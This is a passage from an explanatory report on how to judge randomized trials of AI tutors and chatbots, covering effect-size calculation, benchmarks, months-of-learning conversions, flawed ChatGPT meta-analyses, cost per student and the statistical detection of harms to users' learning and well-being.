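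Encouragement must also change use enough to have a detectable effect on learning. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough*, human tutors raised use of an AI literacy platform by one to four minutes a week, or at most 2.4 hours over a 36-week school year. If an hour on the platform produced as much learning as an hour on Khan Academy, the expected gain would be about 0.01 to 0.02 SD, too small for most trials to detect. The lack of a learning gain in those trials is therefore weak evidence about the effects of heavier use.

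A staggered rollout suits a district that intends to give everyone the tool. Deer Valley could have drawn lots to decide which classes got Goblins in August and which in February. By May, the early classes would have had it for nine months and the late ones for three, and only chance would have decided which had it longer. The district would need to compare the two groups on the same date, rather than compare the late classes' results before and after February.

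Such a trial, randomly assigning 240 classes of 25 students, would have a margin of error of about ±0.12 SD under the WWC's usual assumption about how similar classmates are. If Deer Valley randomly assigned its 42 schools instead, the margin would be about ±0.27 SD. Adjusting for August test scores would narrow both margins, but only assigning by class would be likely to give a useful test of an effect as small as 0.11 SD.

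## How large an effect is

A district told that an AI tutor raised scores by 0.11 SD still has to judge whether that is a lot. The same amount of learning can produce a large effect size in one study and a tiny one in another, depending on the test, the students and the method of calculation. The value of the gain to the district also depends on what other programmes achieve and what the tutor costs.

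### Calculating the effect size

The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) uses a version of the effect size called Hedges' g:

g = ω × (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ pooled SD

pooled SD = √{[(n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²] ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

ω = 1 − 3 ÷ [4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1]

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students in the two groups. The pooled SD measures how widely scores spread within each group. The factor ω corrects for small studies' slight tendency to overstate effects, and is 0.96 for a study of 20 students and 0.99 for one of 80.

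In the handbook's example, 39 students in a reading programme average 59.12 points with an SD of 12.32, and 41 comparison students average 54.34 with an SD of 11.57. The pooled SD is 11.94, so

g = 0.99 × 4.78 ÷ 11.94 = 0.40

An effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to its 66th percentile. But the standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.83, a range that includes both no effect and a huge one.

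The handbook then supposes that the researchers adjust for earlier reading scores. The gap between the groups shrinks from 4.78 points to 3.59, because part of it came from a head start. The effect size falls to 0.30 and the standard error to 0.17. The WWC prefers this adjusted gap, but it always divides by the unadjusted SD. It also accepts the SD of a whole district, state or country. This choice matters a great deal, as the original 4.78 points show:

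| SD used | Size of the SD | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All students in a state, if their scores spread more widely | 16 points | 0.30 |
| Students in the study | 11.94 points | 0.40 |
| What remains after earlier scores explain 40% of the variance | 9.25 points | 0.52 |
| Students in a remedial class, if their scores are more alike | 8 points | 0.60 |
| Averages of classes of 25, with an intraclass correlation of 0.20 | 5.75 points | 0.83 |

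The students have learned the same amount in every row, so a reader comparing two effect sizes needs to know which SD each study used. In the 19-university trial, Li and colleagues used the SD within each class, which leaves out differences between classes. If a fifth of the variance lay between classes, their 0.26 SD would be about 0.23 SD on the usual scale.

### What counts as large in education

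Many researchers still call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Cohen took these cut-offs from social psychology experiments, mostly with American university students. A short experiment can easily shift an attitude by half an SD, but a year of a new mathematics programme rarely raises scores on a broad mathematics test by that much, because the comparison students are also learning mathematics.

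*Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2008) recommends comparing an effect with results for similar programmes, students and tests, with students' normal yearly growth, or with existing gaps between groups of students. It argues that no universal rule for judging an effect's size can work.

Kraft (2020) built a benchmark for effect sizes from randomized trials that measured achievement with standardized tests. The Center for Global Development reports that the sample covered nearly 750 trials and the median effect was 0.10 SD. Kraft divided the effects roughly into thirds, calling those below 0.05 SD small, those from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD medium, and those of 0.20 SD or more large. An effect of 0.15 SD is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, but it is larger than most of the effects in Kraft's sample.

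Large trials tend to find smaller effects. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) found an average effect of about 0.06 SD in large, rigorous education trials. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects in randomized trials were below 0.05 SD, and suspects that many more failures were never published. Kraft partly accepts the pessimistic conclusion that most programmes barely work, but warns against dismissing modest gains as trivial.

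An average effect of 0.06 SD across all students could mean 0.12 SD for the half who used a programme and nothing for the rest. The larger figure is relevant to a school that can raise take-up, but not to one whose students are as likely to ignore the programme as those in the trial.

Kraft's labels suit some AI trials better than others. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee used a standardized test, and its gain of 0.06 SD a year is just inside the medium range. Li and colleagues call their gain of 0.26 SD sizable compared with Kraft's median of 0.10, but the university students in their trial took their own instructors' exams, which follow the course much more closely than a standardized test does. Li and colleagues also cite a closer comparison, an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning in undergraduate science and mathematics, and their result is moderate by that standard.

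### What makes effects look larger

Small samples and selective publication are especially misleading together. With 36 students in each group, a gain must reach about 0.46 SD to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant gains, the published studies of a tutor that truly raises scores by 0.10 SD will average about 0.56 SD. Those of a tutor with no effect will average 0.55 SD, so readers could hardly tell the two tutors apart. With 500 students in each group, the published average for the tutor that works would be 0.17 SD, which is still too high but much closer to the true effect.

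Short studies usually test only what students have just been taught. An AI tutor might raise marks on a fractions unit from 60% to 68%, which is 0.40 SD if the SD is 20 points. If fractions make up a tenth of the end-of-year exam and students forget nothing, the same learning raises the exam mark by 0.8 points, or 0.04 SD if the exam's SD is also 20 points. Kraft would call the first effect large and the second small.

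Tests written by the researchers can increase the difference, especially if they resemble what only one group practised. Recruiting a narrow range of students can also increase it, as the remedial class in the table shows. A vendor's pilot often has several of these features, so Kraft's median is a poor benchmark for it.

An outside evaluator used a quasi-experiment to test Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, at a charter school in the Bronx and found a gain of 0.20 SD after eight weeks. The company advertises this as ten times the effect of a typical mathematics tool. It calculated the typical effect by spreading Kraft's figure of 0.10 SD evenly over a 36-week school year, which gives 0.02 SD for eight weeks.

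But Kraft's median summarizes the final results of trials of different lengths and of many kinds of programme, so it is not a weekly rate of learning for mathematics software. The same arithmetic would make short studies look best simply because they were short. A one-week study that found 0.10 SD would have beaten the typical tool by a factor of 36.

### Personalized practice in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and more careful trial. From January to June 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took an optional Python programming course. GPT-4o drafted the practice problems and teaching assistants checked them. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a real effort.

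The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two ways of ordering the problems. In the comparison group, problems went from easy to hard in a fixed order. In the other group, an algorithm estimated how well each student had mastered the topic and chose the difficulty of the next problem. The algorithm based its estimate partly on a language model's judgments of how many serious attempts the student had made and how productive the chats were. For example, rewriting part of a program's logic counted as a serious attempt, but fixing its spacing did not.

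At the end, students took a written exam in person without digital devices, and external graders marked it. Students with personalized practice scored 0.15 SD higher after adjustment for background, with a margin of error of about ±0.13 SD. Both groups had the chatbot, so this difference measures only the effect of personalizing the order of problems.

Beginners gained 0.215 SD and students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD. Chance could explain the 0.207 SD difference, since its margin of error, estimated from the p-values, is about ±0.27 SD. The difference would also make sense if a fixed order suits experienced students well enough.

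The researchers write that the gain required no extra instruction time, but students with personalized problems practised for about an hour per module, according to The Hechinger Report, compared with half an hour or less for the others. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so the algorithm seems to have kept students working longer on each one. This may be what a good tutor should do, but a school should weigh the extra hours against the gain.

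The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The other 26% dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the course that was not comparable. Chung and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the share of students lost. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the WWC judges the size of the gap rather than its statistical significance. A gap of five percentage points would be around the WWC's cautious limit but would not be statistically significant with this many students.

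### Months of learning

Chung and colleagues also describe their 0.15 SD as six to nine months of additional schooling by some estimates. Accelerate equated the 0.11 SD in its Goblins study with about three months. Both conversions use the same calculation:

months of learning = 12 × effect size ÷ normal growth in a year

Choosing the normal rate of growth is difficult. Chung and colleagues started from the method in Evans and Yuan's *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, which expresses learning gains in developing countries as years of school. A World Bank skills survey implies growth of 0.15 to 0.21 SD per year of schooling, but Chung and colleagues thought Taiwan was more like the United States and Finland, so they used 0.20 to 0.30 SD. Their gain equals six months of schooling at 0.30 SD a year and nine months at 0.20 SD.

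Other conversions assume much faster growth. *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) gives an example in which 0.13 SD equals 0.22 extra years, which implies 0.59 SD a year. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England treats about 1 SD as a year's progress, according to its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2025). The table applies each conversion to both effects.

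| Conversion | Growth assumed per year | 0.11 SD | 0.15 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEF | About 1 SD | 2 months | 2 months |
| Baird and Pane's example | 0.59 SD | 2 months | 3 months |
| Accelerate's figure for Goblins | 0.44 SD | 3 months | 4 months |
| Chung and colleagues | 0.20–0.30 SD | 4–7 months | 6–9 months |
| World Bank survey | 0.15–0.21 SD | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |

The gain in Taipei could therefore equal anything from two months to a year. The conversion to months also accounts for most of the difference between the two headlines. The Taipei effect is about a third larger than the Goblins effect, but its six to nine months is two to three times the three months reported for Goblins.

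None of these figures includes the uncertainty of the trial itself. Even with the growth rates Chung and colleagues chose, the confidence interval for their effect runs from less than one month to about 17 months.

The conversion suits a Python course especially badly. Students at school normally learn reading and mathematics every year, which provides a normal rate of growth to compare an effect with, but most learn no Python in a normal year. If the course itself raised beginners' scores by 1.5 SD in five months, an extra 0.15 SD would equal half a month of the course. Angel Chung, the lead researcher, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was “not a perfect estimate”.

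*Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the claim that the after-school trial in Nigeria produced “the equivalent of two years of typical learning in just six weeks”. Dividing the trial's effect of 0.31 SD by the World Bank survey's rate of 0.15 SD a year gives about two years. In the EEF's table, the same effect is four months. The effect on English alone was 0.23 SD, which is 13 to 18 months by the survey's rates and three months by the EEF's.

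Goblins' claims are inconsistent. Goblins describes a gain of 0.18 SD in a North Carolina county as roughly a full year of typical growth, but at the rate Accelerate used for Arizona, the same gain is about five months.

*Learning during COVID-19*, by NWEA, the maker of the MAP test, explains why researchers still use months of learning despite such problems. Months are easy to calculate, and teachers in one study rated them among the most informative ways to report a result. But they can still mislead teachers who don't know which growth rate they assume. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) recommends considering alternatives, including changes in percentile and the chance of scoring above a given level.

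If scores follow a bell curve, an effect in standard deviations (SD) converts easily into a change in percentile or pass rate. An effect of 0.15 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. If 70% of comparison students pass an exam, about 75% would pass with that gain. These figures depend on the trial's own test rather than a growth rate measured elsewhere, though any flaws in the test still affect them.

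### The ChatGPT meta-analyses

The average effects in the two ChatGPT meta-analyses, 0.70 SD for Deng and colleagues and 0.87 SD for Wang and Fan, are larger than the gains in any trial discussed so far. Lawson and colleagues note that, taken at face value, these averages would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which developers build solely to teach.

The two results are weaker confirmation of each other than they may seem, because 31 of the 51 articles in Wang and Fan's analysis were also in the wider set that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Among the other 20, Lawson and colleagues found a duplicate, a retracted article, an article that didn't compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis. In two further studies, researchers used ChatGPT to prepare their materials, but students never used it.

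Many of the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of what students learned. In Deng and colleagues' set, 48 of 63 comparisons tested learning directly, but in seven of those the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT on the final test, which leaves 41 that measured what students could do alone. In Wang and Fan's set, 36 of 46 tested learning directly, but eight of those allowed ChatGPT on the test, which leaves 28.

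The studies were also small and short. Chung and colleagues examined those that Wang and Fan used to estimate learning gains. The median group had about 36 students, and 31 of 44 studies lasted eight weeks or less. Yet in the 28 comparisons where students were tested without ChatGPT, those who had used it did significantly better in 18. Without selective publication or other bias, studies of that size would show significant gains this often only if the true effect were around 0.55 SD, or somewhat less if researchers adjusted for earlier scores. An effect of 0.55 SD is more than five times Kraft's median. A real effect that large is possible, but selective publication and unequal groups more likely explain much of it.

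Nobody seems to have counted how many of the studies would meet WWC standards. Lawson and colleagues counted well-matched comparisons, finding six of 63 in one set and three of 46 in the other, but they used different criteria. The WWC allows a comparison group to continue with ordinary lessons, so some studies that failed Lawson's checks could pass. But it would reject any study that let only one group use ChatGPT on a test of learning, or that had only one class in each group, and 36 students is about the size of one class.

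*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a critique by other researchers, also reports numerous errors in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and several problems with their analysis. The critics corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving anything, then urged the journal to consider retraction.

Some studies report the standard error of a group's average instead of the standard deviation (SD) of its scores. In a group of 36, the standard error is a sixth of the SD, so mistaking it for the SD would turn an effect of 0.20 SD into 1.20 SD.

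The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, but its notice did not list specific errors, GovTech reported. The journal belongs to the publisher of *Nature*, which is why 404 Media headlined its story *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The paper had recommended that schools use ChatGPT widely across grade levels, and in March Chung and colleagues had cited it as evidence that ChatGPT helps learning on average.

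More meta-analyses are appearing, and *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, a preprint, combines 52 peer-reviewed studies of generative AI published since November 2022. Including only peer-reviewed work excludes some careless studies, but it also excludes unpublished ones, where disappointing results are most likely to be found. For now, a school will learn more from one large trial in a similar setting than from any of these averages.

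### Cost per student

A small gain can be worth having if it is cheap. The Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research*, a summary of Kraft's guidelines, calls cost-effectiveness an absolute necessity in policymaking. The usual measure is the gain per $100 spent on each student:

gain per $100 = 100 × effect size ÷ cost per student

If an AI tutor costs $20 per student and raises scores by 0.02 SD, it yields 0.10 SD per $100. If human tutoring costs $1,500 per student and raises scores by 0.30 SD, it yields 0.02 SD per $100. The AI tutor is five times as cost-effective, but buying 15 licences for one student would not produce a gain of 0.30 SD. For a student who is far behind, perhaps only the human tutor would help enough. The ratio is more useful for comparing programmes with gains of similar size.

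The price of a licence is also only part of the cost. A district usually pays for every student, including those who never log in. If 5% of students use a $20 tutor as recommended, the district pays $400 for each student who does. Using the tutor for half an hour a week over a 36-week school year takes 18 hours that students could have spent learning something else. The trial's effect already accounts for this lost teaching if the comparison group spends those hours in ordinary lessons. When the tool is added to ordinary lessons, as in Nigeria, researchers also need to count the extra hours and the staff who supervise them.

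If the effect is uncertain, so is the cost-effectiveness ratio. If the Khanmigo programme cost $30 per student, its yearly gain of 0.06 SD, with a margin of about ±0.07 SD, would be 0.20 SD per $100, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.43. Reporting only the 0.20 would hide the possibility that the district paid for a programme with no benefit.

Evans and Yuan also propose converting test gains into the extra money students could earn over their lives. A government could then compare a chatbot with a road or a vaccine. But the conversion assumes that the gain lasts into adulthood and raises earnings as much as earlier gains in test scores did. A trial that tests students the week after they stop using a chatbot cannot support either assumption.

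Costs and effects can both change when a programme grows. According to the Shanker Institute's summary, results may not hold for a larger and more typical group of students, and delivery may become harder. An AI tutor's effect may also depend on how motivated the students are, even though the software works the same way for every student. The students in Taipei had volunteered for a course that could help them get into college, and a district that made the same course compulsory could not count on that motivation.

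## How a trial can detect harm

Researchers who test a reading tutor for benefits know to measure reading, because that is what the tutor is meant to improve. Harms are harder to anticipate. The same tutor could lower scores in another subject, make students give up sooner or leave a few of them badly upset, and researchers can detect only the effects they measure.

Low take-up, an unreliable test and a comparison group that uses similar chatbots usually pull the estimated effect towards zero. A company that hopes to show a benefit therefore has a reason to run its trial well, while one that hopes to show no harm can get the result it wants from a poorly run trial.

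Harm can mean that the average user ends up slightly worse off, that one group of users ends up much worse off, or that something terrible happens to very few users. A trial large enough to detect the first kind of harm may be far too small to detect the other two.

### How small a loss a trial can find

The minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with different people:

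minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

An estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would fall short by chance. For 80% of trials to reach the threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger.

When researchers randomize N people individually into two equal groups, the standard error is 2 ÷ √N standard deviations, so

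minimum detectable effect = 5.6 ÷ √N

With 981 people, the number in the best-known trial of chatbots and well-being, the smallest detectable loss is 0.18 SD. Detecting a loss of 0.05 SD requires (5.6 ÷ 0.05)², or roughly 12,500 people.

A 0.05 SD loss of well-being would hardly matter to one person. But suppose well-being follows a bell curve and the lowest 5% of people need professional help. If everyone's well-being falls by that much, the share who need help rises to about 5.5%. In a service with a billion users, that is about five million more people.

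Researchers need fewer participants if they also measure the outcome before the trial. If starting scores explain three-quarters of the variation in final scores, adjusting for them halves the standard error, and about 3,100 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. Testing for many harms at once requires more participants. Researchers who test ten outcomes might lower the significance threshold to 0.005 to avoid false alarms, and a trial of 981 people could then detect only losses of about 0.23 SD or more.

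### Why "not significant" does not mean "safe"

Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.10 SD. A trial with 981 people in two equal groups would have only about a 35% chance of finding a significant loss, so about 65% of such trials would find no significant harm.

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the tool has no effect and check whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they assume that the tool has an effect large enough to matter and check whether the data contradict that instead. They first choose a margin, which is the smallest effect they would care about. The tool passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. These invented results show how the two tests can disagree when the margin is 0.10 SD:

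| People | Estimated effect (90% interval) | Significant harm? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | −0.05 SD (−0.30 to 0.20) | No | Fails, because a large harm is still possible |
| 6,800 | −0.02 SD (−0.06 to 0.02) | No | Passes |
| 12,000 | −0.04 SD (−0.07 to −0.01) | Yes | Passes, because the harm is real but smaller than the margin |

A school that worries only about harm can use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. In the Turkish high school, students who had practised with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than the comparison group, with a 90% interval from about −2.5 to 1.7. GPT Tutor would have passed if the school had decided in advance that the smallest loss worth worrying about was three points, but not if it had chosen two.

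Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results, or they could always pick one wide enough to call the tool harmless. A narrow margin requires a large trial. To have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless tool's effect lies within ±0.05 SD, a trial needs about 13,700 people. An equivalence test also doesn't correct for low take-up. If few people use a harmful chatbot, the average outcome barely falls, and researchers running a large trial could wrongly conclude that the chatbot is harmless.

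### Harm to some users

Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.40 SD in the loneliest tenth of its users and raises it by 0.05 SD in everyone else. The average change is 0.1 × −0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.005 SD, so the chatbot looks harmless. In a trial of 981 people, the loneliest tenth is 98 people. The minimum detectable effect for a group that small is about 0.57 SD, so the trial would miss the harm to them about half the time.

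Researchers often want to know whether one group suffers more than another, as first-generation students may have at the University of Maryland. To find out, they have to test the difference between the two effects. A loss that is significant in one group but not in the other isn't enough, since the smaller group's result will usually be less certain. With 981 people split evenly between the two groups, a trial is likely to detect the difference only if it is at least about 0.36 SD.

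Searching through many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many outcomes does. Researchers should name in advance a few groups where they have some reason to expect harm, and recruit extra people from them.

A trial can also count the people in each group who get worse by at least an amount set in advance. A chatbot could improve the average outcome while 8% of its users get worse, compared with 4% of people without it. Detecting that difference takes about 550 people in each group.

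HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* describes a study that used repeated surveys to imitate a randomized trial. The study found no evidence that regular AI use causes depression, and no significant differences between the groups of users it compared. The investigators still warned that AI might harm people who are isolated, already have a psychiatric condition or use technology compulsively. They were right to, because finding no significant difference between groups doesn't prove safety any more than finding no significant average effect does.

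### Rare and severe events

If each user has a probability p of some severe event, the chance that none of n users experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a trial records no events, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for a rare event

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and none has a psychotic episode, the true rate over four weeks could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million people in a service with a billion users. This limit comes from the rule of three: when an event happens to none of the n people observed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

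Harm is hard to detect even when events occur during a trial, because some of them would have happened anyway. Suppose 0.1% of people have a mental health crisis in a given month, and a chatbot doubles the risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Most of what the public knows about such events comes from the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. Other reports described users who became delusional after long conversations. Researchers can learn from these cases what to look for, but not how often it happens or whether the chatbot was the cause. If 0.1% of people have a crisis in any given month, then among a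 billion users a million would have one every month even if the chatbot affected nobody.

The timing of surveys also matters. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A trial that surveys people only at the start and the end will miss someone who has a crisis in week two and recovers before the final survey, or who never returns to take it.

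Chatbot companies have enough users to study rare events. If a company randomly assigned five million users to a new version and five million to the old one, it could detect a rise from 0.100% to about 0.106% in the share of users whose conversations show signs of crisis. The logs would not record what happened to people who stopped using the chatbot, so the company would also need hospital records or follow-up surveys.

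### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a trial of 981 adults in the United States. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

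The researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The prompts changed what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper from the trial, reports that 43% of conversations in the personal group were about emotional support, compared with 10% in the open-ended group.

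The table shows the main differences in points, after adjustment for starting scores, age, gender and daily usage time.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal compared with open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people (0–5) | Not significant | +0.03, not significant | Not significant |
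| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

These differences are small. A difference of 0.04 points in loneliness is about 0.05 SD, and a difference of 0.11 points in emotional dependence is about 0.15 SD. The voice modes also lost their advantage among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

The reported p-values make the results look more certain than they probably are. The p-value for the neutral voice's effect on loneliness is 0.005, which implies a standard error of about 0.014 points. But we would expect about 0.029 points, given roughly 327 people in each mode, the spread of starting scores, and how well those scores predicted final ones. The implied standard errors for the other three outcomes are also about half what we would expect. Counting each person's four weekly surveys as four different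 people would make the standard errors this small, though the paper does not describe doing so. With the larger standard error, the p-value for loneliness would be about 0.16, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Adjusting for usage time is also a problem because the mode affected usage, which ranged from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to talk longer ended up lonelier, socialized less and reported more dependence and problematic use. This is the paper's most alarming finding, but it comes from comparing heavy users with light users.

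Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused this. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier. The lack of a comparison group also limits what the trial can show about vulnerable people. Participants with a stronger tendency towards attachment became lonelier than others, but they might have done so without ChatGPT.

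The trial also lost 61% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving 981 in the results. Attrition that high exceeds the WWC's cautious limit even if the groups lost people at equal rates. The researchers excluded people who skipped three daily tasks in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. The assigned chatbot could have influenced all of these behaviors. Someone who found the daily conversations upsetting, or who became too depressed to answer surveys, would be missing from the results.

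The starting scores for emotional dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, after people had started using their assigned chatbot. If one voice made people dependent within days, adjusting for those scores would remove part of that harm from the estimated effect. Still, average dependence was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants reported almost none, though a few could have become strongly dependent without moving the average much.

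### Relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with much lower attrition, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less like a friend to its user. At one extreme its replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of having had its own experiences, and at the other they were cold and formal.

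The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings between these extremes, to emotional or political conversations, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% reached the final session, and dropout rates did not differ between the groups, so attrition was well within the WWC's limits.

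Compared with relationship-avoiding settings, relationship-seeking settings changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The emotional health result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 SD. This is evidence that four weeks with relationship-seeking settings did no more harm to average emotional health than the same period with relationship-avoiding ones. The type of conversation had a slightly larger effect, as people assigned to emotional conversations ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01).

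Relationship-seeking settings made people more attached. They raised participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their interest in future AI companionship by nearly as much.

To look for harm that averages could hide, Kirk and colleagues tracked each person's ratings over time. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the AI less as the weeks passed but felt sadder when the conversations ended. They then calculated

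number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The risks were roughly 25% and 21%, respectively. There was one additional case for every 11 people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations, compared with those who had neither.

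These figures are better treated as an early warning than as a rate of addiction. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it counts a person whose ratings barely moved the same as one in distress. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and being sad to lose something pleasant is not a disorder.

The trial also had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one session with the AI. People who had a month of emotional conversations ended up with about the same emotional health as that group, while people who discussed politics did slightly better. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed an opportunity to feel better, rather than being directly harmed. This is plausible but uncertain, because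 people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

### Comparisons with people who have no chatbot

In a 21-day trial summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Without adjustment for starting scores, a trial that small has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.41 SD, so it could easily have missed a worrying harm.

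Researchers can also ask people who already use AI to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), one group gave up AI for 14 days and the other for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). This is more direct evidence than either of the four-week trials that everyday AI use can increase loneliness. But it is far from conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in, and people who blamed AI for their isolation may have expected to feel better without it. Those most attached to a chatbot may also have refused to take part, as many of METR's developers did when they had to work without AI.

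Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than a survey of people who choose their own level of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being and less contact with people, but unhappy people may turn to companions more. The researchers also changed their questions about companionship between the first and second surveys.

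Trials of mental health tools are more likely to include people without the tool, because researchers can put them on a waiting list. In a trial published in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a 12-week AI programme, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, ReachMD reports. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, describes the findings as encouraging, though the investigators wrote that the tool is “likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool”.

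The trial had 336 students in the AI group and 328 on the waiting list, enough to detect an average difference of about 0.22 SD, or a smaller one after adjusting for starting symptoms. Even if none of the 336 had a severe reaction to the AI, the true rate of such reactions could still be 0.9%.

*AI-Powered Prevention and Early Intervention for Stress, Depression, and Anxiety*, an October 2026 working paper from Harvard Business School, is in Stanford SCALE's list of randomized trials. Its first two authors, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, also led an earlier trial of the well-being app Flourish. In that trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 486 students either got the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. Both lead authors worked for Flourish Science, the company behind the app.

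A developer has good reasons to measure the symptoms its app is supposed to relieve, but less reason to measure dependence on the app. Average anxiety can fall even if a few users get worse or stop seeing friends. A safety assessment therefore needs the number of people who deteriorated in each group and the reasons people gave for leaving the trial. Comparing the app with a waiting list can also make it look more effective than it is, if people on the list put off seeking other help because they expect to get the app soon.

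### Randomizing people to a suspected harm

Researchers can't ethically assign people to something already known to be harmful. A trial is easier to justify when informed people disagree about whether a product does harm, participants understand the risk and agree to it, and the result could protect others. Chatbots often meet the first condition. Millions of people already use them without any monitoring, but that does not by itself justify giving a chatbot to someone who would otherwise have avoided it.

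Several designs reduce the risk. Researchers can ask a random group of current users to stop, as in the deactivation experiment, or randomly add a safeguard such as a reminder to take breaks. If a company is about to launch a feature anyway, drawing lots to decide who gets it first exposes only people who would soon have had it. Researchers can also keep the suspected harm within the range people already encounter in commercial products. The median model released in 2025 was moderately relationship-seeking on the scale Kirk and colleagues used.

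In the United States, an ethics board must usually approve federally funded research on people. The rules exempt many studies of normal teaching practices, but only if the research is unlikely to reduce students' opportunity to learn required material. Researchers who suspect that a chatbot reduces how much students learn would have difficulty claiming this exemption. The WWC's ratings do not depend on whether researchers watched for harm during a trial, so a study can earn the top rating without a plan for stopping the trial early.

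Medical trials have stricter rules. Researchers must record adverse events in every group and quickly report serious ones, such as deaths and hospital admissions, even if they doubt that the treatment caused them. In large or risky trials, an independent committee also examines the results during the trial and can recommend stopping. The committee needs a stricter threshold for each check than the usual 0.05, because five checks at that level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

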